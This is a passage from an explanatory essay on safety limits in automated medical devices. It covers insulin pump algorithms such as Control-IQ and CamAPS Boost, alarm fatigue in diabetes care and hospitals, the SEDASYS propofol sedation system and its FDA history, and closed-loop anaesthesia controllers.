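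The review *Severe Hypoglycemia* finds that suspending insulin delivery reduces moderate and severe episodes, particularly in people with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. A pump that needed the user's approval before suspending delivery would be most dangerous for these people, because they get few or no warning symptoms.

### Control-IQ

Suspending insulin can only prevent low glucose, so a system has to add insulin to bring down high glucose. Control-IQ has some of the clearest published limits on doing so. It runs on a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, uses an algorithm from the University of Virginia and went on sale in the United States in January 2020. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) sets out its rules, which depend on the glucose level the system predicts for 30 minutes ahead.

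| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction bolus, at most once an hour |

For the correction bolus, Control-IQ calculates the dose that should bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose by 40 mg/dL, predicted glucose is 230 and no earlier insulin is still active. The full correction would be (230 − 110)/40 = 3 units, so Control-IQ delivers 1.8, which should bring glucose down to 158.

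Withholding 40% of the dose matters most when the sensor is wrong. If it is reading 70 mg/dL too high, glucose is actually heading for 160. The full three units would lower it to 40, which is an emergency, whereas 1.8 units would lower it to 88. The hourly limit helps in a similar way. Insulin has its greatest effect within about an hour, so the sensor has time to register most of the last dose's effect before the system may give another.

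According to Tandem Diabetes Care's quick reference guide, Control-IQ gives no automatic correction within 60 minutes of any other bolus, even one that the wearer cancelled, and none at all while the Sleep setting is on. During Sleep it adjusts the background insulin rate instead and aims for a narrower range of 112.5 to 120 mg/dL. The system therefore can't give its larger doses when the wearer is least able to notice a mistake. Glucose control seems to suffer little, because there are no meals to deal with. Breton and Kovatchev found that users with type 1 diabetes had their best control between 4 and 7 a.m., when median time in range was above 90%.

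If sensor data stops for 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops adjusting insulin and returns to the rates in the wearer's preset profile. When the data returns, automatic control resumes by itself. This is much less trouble for the wearer than the requests and countdowns of the MiniMed pumps. But the pump can't respond to falling glucose while it has no readings, and a preset rate may be too high for that night.

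In the main randomised trial, 168 people aged 14 and over used either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automatic dosing for six months, and all of them completed the trial. Boughton and Hovorka report that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. According to Breton and Kovatchev, Control-IQ also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.9 percentage points relative to the control group, and no one using it had a severe hypoglycaemic episode. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds a similar gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points.

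Breton and Kovatchev's data cover 9,451 people who used the system for a year. Almost 99% of them had previously used Basal-IQ, Tandem's predictive suspension software, which can withhold insulin but not add it. Comparing their results before and after the switch is therefore a rough test of the effect of letting software add insulin. Median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 1%. Users kept automatic control on for a median of 94% of the time, with no significant decline over the year. The study had no control group, its users were early adopters already comfortable with the technology, and both authors work at the university that developed the algorithm. Even so, the figures show little sign that limited automatic additions made low glucose a bigger problem.

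Tandem still limits automatic corrections to one an hour, according to a comparison of insulin systems by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators. MiniMed allows them as often as every five minutes. No trial described here compares the two limits directly, so it isn't clear how much safer the longer wait is.

### The Cambridge algorithm

Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed a third set of rules. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, describe a version in which an algorithm on a phone sets a new background rate every ten minutes, aiming for about 105 mg/dL. The algorithm caps the rate and stops insulin when glucose is at or below 77 mg/dL or falling rapidly. Control-IQ acts on a predicted 70 and the Flex, in the example above, on a predicted 80, so the three systems differ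 more in method than in how low they let glucose go. If the Cambridge system loses its sensor data, the pump returns to its preset rates within 30 minutes, compared with 20 for Control-IQ.

The Cambridge researchers also had to plan for a lost connection between phone and pump. In earlier versions, the pump went back to its preset rates when this happened, even if glucose was falling. For this version, they used a pump that received the sensor's signal directly and could suspend insulin by itself, so it could still stop delivery when the phone was out of range, although the system could no longer add insulin.

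The Cambridge team's check on the sensor was similarly one-sided. Participants recalibrated it if it read more than 54 mg/dL above a fingerstick, but the protocol has no matching rule for a sensor that reads too low. On the 670G, a large enough disagreement in either direction triggered a request. The Cambridge team based its instructions on simulations of the risks of both high and low glucose. A falsely high reading leads to an overdose, so it makes sense to ask for help with that error first.

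Bally and colleagues cite an earlier 12-week home trial, by several of the same researchers, in which adults' glucose was in range 68% of the time with closed-loop control and 57% without it.

### Stubborn highs and boost modes

Limits on adding insulin work badly when the wearer needs much more than usual. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) lists illness, the days before a period, high-fat meals and the hormone surges of puberty as typical causes of this greater need. The algorithm reaches its maximum, glucose stays high, and the wearer has to give a correction dose by hand.

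Those corrections carry the risk that the limits were meant to prevent. Someone who takes 3 units at 10 p.m., sees no improvement by 10:30 and takes another 3 will have both doses working strongly by about 11:15, and some of that insulin will still be active in the early hours. A bolus calculator allows for insulin that the pump has already delivered, but the wearer may ignore its advice or use a syringe, and MiniMed's guide warns that the pump doesn't count injected insulin. On Control-IQ, a manual bolus also blocks automatic corrections for the next hour. So a cap can make the algorithm's own doses safer and still leave the wearer with much of the danger, because a tired person reacting to a high reading now decides the dose.

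One remedy is to change the correction factor, the setting for how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* (2026) recommends a stronger one for people whose glucose is often high. If the wearer in the earlier example strengthened it from 40 to 30, the full correction would be 4 units and the automatic dose 2.4. But the new setting would also apply on days when the wearer is well.

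CamAPS FX, the commercial app that runs the Cambridge algorithm, has a temporary mode called Boost. The wearer turns it on for a chosen period, and the algorithm delivers about 35% more insulin than it otherwise would. The algorithm still responds to the sensor, and Boost switches off when glucose reaches the target, even if the chosen period hasn't ended. The wearer supplies a fact that the sensor can't measure, such as the start of a cold, and leaves the dosing to the algorithm. The opposite mode, Ease-off, raises the target, reduces insulin and stops it below 126 mg/dL.

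Ware and colleagues checked whether Boost led to more low glucose. They used eight weeks of data from each of 76 people, aged 1 to 80, who had taken part in four randomised trials of the app. They compared days with at least 30 minutes of Boost against days with none.

| Average share of the day | Boost days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% |
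| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% |

Time below 70 was practically the same on days with and without Boost. The confidence interval runs from 0.28 percentage points lower on Boost days to 0.07 points higher, and 0.07% of a day is about one minute. The researchers conclude that Boost is safe. People presumably turned it on because their glucose was already high, so the higher glucose on Boost days doesn't show that it fails.

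However, that same difference between the days weakens the safety result. Someone who is ill and running high should have fewer lows than usual, so an equal amount of time below 70 might hide a small increase caused by Boost. The comparison also ended each day at midnight, so if a wearer used Boost at 11 p.m. and went low at 2 a.m., the low counted towards the next day. People typically used Boost modestly, for a median of 103 minutes on the days they used it. At the participants' average background rate of about 1 unit an hour, that comes to roughly 0.6 units of extra insulin, far less than many people would give themselves by hand. A trial that randomly assigned people with stubborn highs to Boost or to manual corrections would show whether Boost prevents overcorrection, but this study had no such comparison.

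## Alarms that people stop answering

Every insulin system described so far relies at some point on a person responding to an alert. People respond less when alarms are frequent or usually false, which clinicians call *alarm fatigue*. The decline is partly tiredness and partly a sensible reaction to how rarely an alarm is true.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that danger is present in 1% of the intervals a monitor checks, and that its alarm catches 95% of dangers and sounds falsely in 5% of safe intervals. In 10,000 intervals, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 dangers and in 495 of the 9,900 safe intervals. Although both error rates are only 5%, just 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are true.

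| Intervals with danger | Dangers caught | False alarms in safe intervals | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Catching every danger hardly changes the share of alarms that are true, because nearly all the alarms come from the safe intervals. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% triples that share. The last two rows show that the same alarm can be useful in one place and nearly worthless in another.

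According to *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue*, a pulse oximeter alarm limit of 90% oxygen saturation works well in operating rooms, where patients can suddenly lose their airway and an expert is standing by. When continuous oximetry spread to general wards in 1999, the same limit set off a great many alarms, because patients moved about and disturbed the sensor, and many briefly stopped breathing in their sleep and recovered unaided.

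A nurse should still take seriously an alarm that is true 16% of the time, because it raises the chance of danger from 1% to 16%. If checking at once carries a loss of 1 and ignoring a real danger carries a loss of 100, ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 16. But the nurse can usually finish the current task first. If a five-minute delay carries a loss of 5 when the danger is real, waiting has an expected loss of 0.16 × 5 = 0.8, slightly less than checking at once. When only 2% of alarms are true, waiting is no worse than checking at once even if the delay carries a loss of 50. Waiting is reasonable on average but may still be fatal when the alarm is real. Users who approve an AI agent's permission requests all day face the same tradeoff.

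### Alarms from insulin systems

*The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Of these, 515 used automated insulin delivery, 244 used a glucose monitor alone, and 79 used a monitor with a pump that they mostly controlled themselves. The table compares the two larger groups. The odds ratios adjust for age, gender and years with diabetes, and compare answers across the whole five-point scale.

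| | Automated delivery | Monitor alone | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 49% | 32% | 1.98 (1.48–2.65) |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 36% | 20% | 1.86 (1.40–2.47) |
| Often or always overcorrect low glucose | 34% | 26% | 1.61 (1.20–2.15) |
| Often or always overcorrect high glucose | 17% | 20% | 0.85 (0.63–1.15) |

The paper's text gives 37% for ignoring alarms, along with a count that doesn't match. The counts in its table, 187 of 515, come to 36%.

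Automated systems have more to report, such as a blocked tube, a change of mode or a dose the algorithm can't calculate. Everett and colleagues add that one low reading can set off alarms on the pump, a phone and a watch, and the user has to dismiss each one separately. Ignoring some of these alarms may be harmless, because the pump is often already dealing with the problem. The survey didn't include a question about which alarms people ignored.

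Alerts can themselves cause harm by prompting people to overcorrect. Across all three groups, 32% of respondents said that after an alert they often or always overcorrected low glucose, typically by eating too much or taking too little insulin, and 18% said the same of high glucose. Automation makes a full-sized snack more likely to be too much. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues, 2020) explains that by the time glucose is nearly low, the system has often delivered no insulin for a while, so as little as 4 grams of carbohydrate may be enough. Manual corrections for high glucose can also overshoot because the pump has already responded. An alert that shows only the glucose level leaves out how much the pump has already adjusted insulin, which is what the wearer most needs to know.

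The survey has serious limits. Only 18% of the 5,650 people invited responded, and people who are annoyed by alarms may have been keener to answer. The researchers relied on self-reports and had no data from the devices. A survey at one point in time also can't show that switching to automated delivery caused anyone to ignore alarms. The definition of users of automated delivery probably biased the results toward understating the problem. Respondents counted as users only if they used it at least five days a week, which excluded anyone who had given up on it because of the alarms, as many 670G users did.

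People caring for children with diabetes have this problem too. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, cite a survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly.

### Alarms in hospitals

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

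Even a true alarm may need no response. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) therefore separates valid alarms, which describe the patient correctly, from actionable ones, which led or should have led someone to intervene or consult a colleague. The researchers filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On the general ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

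They also timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. The table shows response times from their statistical model, by the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
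| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw ward figures, the median response was a little faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were, and either could explain part of the pattern.

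A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses are quite good at telling alarms apart. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that the average response time was more than ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. But HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms, out of 11,745, in about a minute on average. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses also responded faster if an earlier alarm had needed intervention, and slower later in the shift.

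Hospital staff sometimes misjudge alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, reported between 2009 and 2012 to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

### Waiting before sounding

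The simplest way to remove false alarms is to wait a few seconds to see whether the problem goes away. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay matters little where people take minutes to arrive. On the children's ward, a typical response took about ten minutes, so a 15-second delay would add less than 3%.

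Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* tests this on more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% removed 88% of the oxygen alarms, and a 15-second delay removed 71% of the rest, leaving about one in 28. Similar changes to the pulse limits brought the total to 4.2 alarms per patient per day, compared with 83 under critical-care settings. The time a nurse would spend exposed to alarms fell from 72 minutes a shift to 3.6.

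Those figures come from replaying old data, so they can't show whether nurses responded faster. *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue Events* (Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues, 2010) compared a surgical ward before and after it introduced continuous oximetry with alerts to nurses' pagers. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days, while rates in two comparison units didn't change. *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023) cites a fall in deaths from opioid-induced breathing failure from 0.02% to 0.0009%. On a typical general ward, nurses check vital signs only every four to eight hours. These results show that having an alarm that rarely sounds is better than having no continuous alarm, but not that an 80% limit is as safe as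 a 90% one.

Glucose changes more slowly than blood oxygen, so a glucose alarm can wait longer. Giza and colleagues describe a rule that uses three consecutive readings instead of one. The rule reduced the extra alarms that a tighter glucose target would have caused.

### Priorities and personal limits

The San Francisco monitors used different sounds to rank alarms. A crisis sounded three beeps over and over, a warning two beeps, and an advisory one, while a message appeared only as silent text. Ranking works if the loudest sounds go to alarms that are both urgent and usually right. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, accuracy across the six kinds of alarm Drew's team checked ranged from 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation. The manufacturer had classed both as crises.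 The hospital had sensibly lowered the first to a warning, but it had also raised atrial fibrillation, which can last for days, from a silent message to a beep. Persistent atrial fibrillation became one cause of excessive alarms, and Drew and colleagues recommend sounding an alarm only when the atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

Giving people better information about an alarm can help as much as reducing the number of alarms. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, a smartwatch that helped nurses decide which alarms to answer cut the median response time for actionable alarms from 8.1 minutes to 3.3.

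Setting alarm limits for each patient helps when a patient's normal readings are unusual. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, cites a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. Boughton and colleagues advise wearers of insulin systems to choose alarms for safety, above all for low glucose, and not to turn on others just because they are available. They also suggest silencing alarms overnight, or giving safety alarms a distinct sound and setting the rest to vibrate only.

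Modest reductions in alarms may achieve little. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* found that new default settings and staff training cut alarms at one intensive care unit from 64,500 to 49,319 but didn't improve alarm fatigue. Base rates may explain this. If 10 alarms in 100 are real, removing 24 false ones raises the share that are real only to 13%, a change that a nurse would hardly notice.

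A trial in Istanbul had better results, though they are hard to trust. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues put a card under each monitor reminding nurses to check its settings (*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, 2026). After 15 days, response times were 15% to 23% shorter, but repeated alarms had fallen by only 8% to 10%, so the card may have worked mainly by keeping alarms on nurses' minds. The researchers assigned whole units to the card or to usual care without randomising them. Several of the comparison group's averages before and after the trial are also identical to the last decimal place, which is unlikely for two separate 24-hour observations.

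### Getting louder

An alarm can also start quietly and become louder only if nobody answers. According to Medtronic MiniMed's *MiniMed 780G System Technical Guide*, if the pump is set to sound, it beeps for the first five minutes, beeps and vibrates from the sixth to the ninth, and may sound a siren at ten. A wearer who is awake can clear the alert before it disturbs anyone else, and one who is asleep gets an alert that becomes harder to sleep through. The weakness is that the siren can follow an unanswered alert for an expired sensor or a missed calibration, as well as one for glucose below 54 mg/dL, so a wearer woken by it still can't tell whether there is an emergency or a routine task to do.

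Hospitals can send an unanswered alarm to another person instead of making it louder. On the Dartmouth wards, an alarm goes first to the responsible nurse. McGrath (2023) reports that about 85% of alarm conditions there ended within 30 seconds, and more than 99% ended before the system alerted anyone else.

### The alarm that mattered

Every method of removing alarms will sometimes remove a real one. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues that checks heart-rhythm alarms against blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms, but also 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Drew's month of data from the San Francisco units included about 12 true ventricular tachycardia alarms for episodes long enough to treat, so the same suppression rate would have removed roughly one of those alarms a month.

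A stricter limit can also delay an alarm. *No Patient Shall Be Harmed By Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression*, APSF's proceedings of a 2011 conference, warns that when a patient is receiving extra oxygen, saturation can stay normal while carbon dioxide builds up to a lethal level. An 80% limit would lengthen an already dangerous delay. In newborn intensive care, *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* cautions that averaging readings over a longer period reduces alarms but may hide swings in oxygen. The 780G detects a blocked tube from the amount of insulin that doesn't get through, so at one unit an hour its alarm typically takes about three hours to sound. A more sensitive detector would sound sooner but would presumably give more false alarms.

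Whether suppressing alarms is worthwhile depends on the share of dangers that set off an alarm, multiplied by the chance that somebody responds in time. If an alarm catches 95% of dangers and gets a timely response 60% of the time, it protects against 57% of them. If suppression then removes 9.4% of the true alarms, the share caught falls to 86%, and the response rate has to rise to just over 66% to make up for it. That seems achievable, but none of these studies measured both numbers on the same ward. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, likewise found little direct evidence on whether such programmes affect how well staff watch their patients, or whether the improvements last.

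The calculation also treats all dangers as equally bad, which would be a mistake if the suppressed alarms warned of the deadliest ones. Designers can reduce that risk by handling each type of alarm separately. Aboukhalil's algorithm suppressed true alarms only for ventricular tachycardia, so a hospital could let all of those alarms sound and use the algorithm for the other types.

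## Automated sedation and anaesthesia with a clinician in the room

In an endoscopy room or an operating theatre, a clinician is already beside the patient and can respond to an alarm in seconds, whereas a nurse on a hospital ward may take ten minutes. Escalating causes little delay, so a device there can do it often. The best-documented example is SEDASYS, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery. It gave the sedative propofol to people having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat.

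Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but a dose slightly higher than the one that makes a patient drowsy can stop their breathing, and it has no antidote. Its US label therefore says that only people trained in general anaesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) reports that the FDA refused a petition from gastroenterologists to remove this warning. Ethicon designed SEDASYS so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse without that training could give propofol.

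### How SEDASYS controlled the drug

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the device monitored patients. It measured oxygen saturation, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, which it detected from carbon dioxide in the exhaled air. It also tested whether the patient was still responsive by giving an audible prompt, vibrating a handset and timing how long the patient took to squeeze it. An earpiece or speaker alone isn't enough for this test, because a sedated patient may hear a prompt and not react. If a patient couldn't use the handset, for example because of deafness or severe arthritis, a clinician checked for a response and answered the prompt instead.

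The clinician chose the dose rate, which could start no higher than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. SEDASYS calculated a loading dose, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. The clinician could raise the rate at most once every three minutes, and the size of the increase depended on how responsive the patient was. For brief discomfort, a button delivered an extra 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, at most once every 90 seconds.

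The device responded to signs of trouble as follows.

| What SEDASYS detected | What it did by itself | What it left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute | Nothing |
| Saturation of 92%, or slowing breathing (yellow alarm) | Paused propofol, then restarted at a lower rate once the alarm cleared | Assessing the patient |
| Saturation of 88% or less | Raised oxygen flow to 12 litres a minute | Nothing further |
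| Saturation of 85% or less, or breathing that had stopped (red alarm) | Stopped propofol | Treating the patient and restarting the drug |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure (red alarm) | Sounded the alarm only | Deciding whether to change the dose |

In the last row, SEDASYS left the decision to the doctor because a low blood pressure reading alone doesn't show the cause. Low blood pressure can be a sign of too much propofol, but it can also come from a vasovagal reaction, a kind of faint, and in that case cutting the drug may not help. SEDASYS kept the drug running in the meantime, so the message was an alert and not an escalation, even though it was red.

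SEDASYS could pause, reduce or stop propofol by itself, but it never raised the dose above what the clinician had ordered. The reasoning is similar to that for insulin pumps. Too much propofol can stop the patient breathing, while too little leaves the patient uncomfortable, which the nurse can see and respond to by pressing the button. The sensors were also better at detecting oversedation than pain. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2014 article, points out that a machine can't adjust sedation to the discomfort expected at a particular step of the procedure. The gastroenterologist can anticipate that discomfort, because they know when the scope is about to go round a bend in the bowel.

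The limits on staff were much looser. Pressing the extra-dose button every 90 seconds would add about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so a clinician could more than triple the maximum starting rate. The device warned against an extra dose during an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, but still delivered it. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of the propofol given. As with manual insulin corrections, the software had the strictest limits, and a person decided whether to give the riskiest doses.

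### The trial of 1,000 patients

From March to October 2007, eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or to the usual combination of midazolam (an older sedative) and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting.

The main outcome combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. For colonoscopy, the average was 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the usual drugs, a statistically significant difference. For upper endoscopy, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The table combines the two procedures except where noted.

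| Outcome | SEDASYS (496 patients) | Usual drugs (504 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90% for over 15 seconds | 7% | 16% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds | 36% | 35% |
| Deeper sedation than intended | 12 patients | 5 patients |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |

The second row suggests that SEDASYS made pauses in breathing less harmful more than it prevented them. Extra oxygen probably explains part of the benefit. The trial required at least 2 litres a minute for patients on the usual drugs, while SEDASYS automatically raised the flow to 8 or 12 when saturation fell. A nurse who turned up the oxygen as promptly might have achieved some of the same improvement without automatic control of the drug.

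The main worry was that patients would be sedated more deeply than intended. According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the dispute that followed, five SEDASYS patients and one control patient reached general anaesthesia. These numbers are small, and if both methods carried the same risk, a split at least this unfavourable to SEDASYS would occur by chance about 11% of the time. For the 12 and 5 in the table, the figure is about 7%. But propofol is known to cause this problem, so dismissing the difference would have been unwise.

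### Refusal and approval

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions. The agency's device centre still refused approval in February 2010. It called the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and concluded that only people trained in general anaesthesia should use the device, a restriction that would have defeated its purpose. Ethicon replied that the episodes were brief and that none of the five patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or lost oxygen.

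Both positions are reasonable. Ethicon described the harm that had occurred, while the FDA was worried about what might happen if a patient became unresponsive and the nurse had never managed that before. No SEDASYS patient had a serious adverse event, but with 496 patients the true rate could have been as high as 6 in 1,000.

Ethicon had tested SEDASYS against the drugs that gastroenterology teams already used, but the FDA wanted a comparison with propofol given by people trained in anaesthesia. The FDA also objected that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's training programme enabled nurses to deal with deep sedation.

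Ethicon appealed, then dropped the appeal in December 2011 when the FDA agreed to review its decision, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports. The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, but only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. One team member, trained in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing, had to manage the sedation and do nothing else. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site, ready to respond to an emergency.

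The last condition could have been temporary. The FDA ordered two studies to find out whether it was necessary. The first would record how trained staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the condition in place. Even if staff had a 99% chance of responding to each alarm, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 alarms. The second study, with 7,430 patients, aimed to show that no more than one patient in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional.

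### Why SEDASYS failed

Ethicon launched the device in October 2014 and announced its withdrawal in March 2016. Gizmodo Australia reports that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company as saying that it wanted to concentrate on products with better prospects for growth. Johnson & Johnson had just announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business. The cuts may explain the timing of the withdrawal, but not why so few hospitals bought the machine.

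Injuries don't seem to have been the reason. A serious recall in 2015 was over plastic damaged by the wrong disinfectants, not over dosing, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed SEDASYS, telling the FDA that there was little safety data and that the device could neither prevent nor manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* (Becker's ASC Review). *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (Engadget, 2016) attributes part of the slow uptake to the society's campaign. But the society later issued guidance on bringing such devices into practice, so outright resistance can't fully explain the slow uptake.

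*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) gives three other reasons: the device could lower the dose but not raise it by itself, it worked too slowly for busy endoscopy clinics, and the FDA had approved it for no more than moderate sedation. The first reason seems the weakest, since someone only had to press a button to raise the dose, and the FDA required a person to watch the patient full-time anyway. The second is more convincing, because the average procedure in the early studies of SEDASYS took about seven minutes, so a three-minute loading dose was a noticeable delay.

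Limited depth of sedation was probably a bigger problem, because many clinics were already using anaesthesia services. The review *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that these services took part in 16.7% of American outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015. Doctors in the trial preferred SEDASYS to midazolam, but a clinic with its own anaesthetist could already use propofol at whatever depth the patient needed. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (2014) that successful procedures often require deep sedation and that the device might even raise costs.

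SEDASYS was supposed to appeal mainly by making sedation cheaper. Engadget puts the cost at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine, compared with $2,000 with an anaesthesiologist. But clinics that bought it still needed an anaesthesia professional on site. A large hospital could share one among several rooms, while a small clinic might have had to employ one mainly to stand by. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* concludes that most hospitals would not have gained financially. The limited depth of sedation and the staffing condition seem enough to explain the poor sales. The FDA's caution was understandable, but the condition removed much of the saving before the completion of studies that might have persuaded the agency to lift it.

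### Steering anaesthesia by brain activity

Letting an automatic controller raise the dose by itself is easier to justify during general anaesthesia than during a colonoscopy. The patient is usually on a ventilator, so a dose that stops breathing is not an emergency, although it can still lower blood pressure dangerously. Giving too little drug is also much more serious, because the patient may wake during surgery and, after a muscle relaxant, be unable to move or speak.

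Most of these controllers rely on the bispectral index, which a monitor calculates from electrical activity picked up by sensors on the forehead. The index runs from 100 in a fully awake person to 0 when the monitor detects no brain activity, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. It summarises the signal statistically and does not measure consciousness directly.

Many countries already use a simpler technology called target-controlled infusion. The anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration, and a pump uses a mathematical model of the body to calculate the infusion rate that should produce it. The pump gets no feedback from the patient, so the anaesthetist has to watch the patient and adjust the target. A closed-loop system uses the index to adjust the target itself.

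A basic controller responds both to the current error and to how long the error has lasted. Suppose the target index is 50, and let e be the number of points by which the reading exceeds it. Let E be the total of those excess points over time, measured in point-minutes. An illustrative rule for changing the target concentration, in micrograms per millilitre, would be

change = 0.05e + 0.01E.

If the index has been at 60 for two minutes, e is 10 and E is 20, so the controller raises the concentration by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, perhaps from 3.0 to 3.7. Without the second term, the index would stay a little too high in patients who need more drug than usual.

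That term also makes a false reading more harmful. Forehead muscle activity can raise the index, and so can interference from the electrical instruments surgeons use to cut tissue and seal blood vessels. Ketamine, another anaesthetic, can raise it while making the patient less conscious. If something keeps the index ten points too high, the controller will go on adding propofol until the display shows 50 and the true value is 40. The patient will then be more deeply anaesthetised than anyone intended, even though the display shows the index on target.

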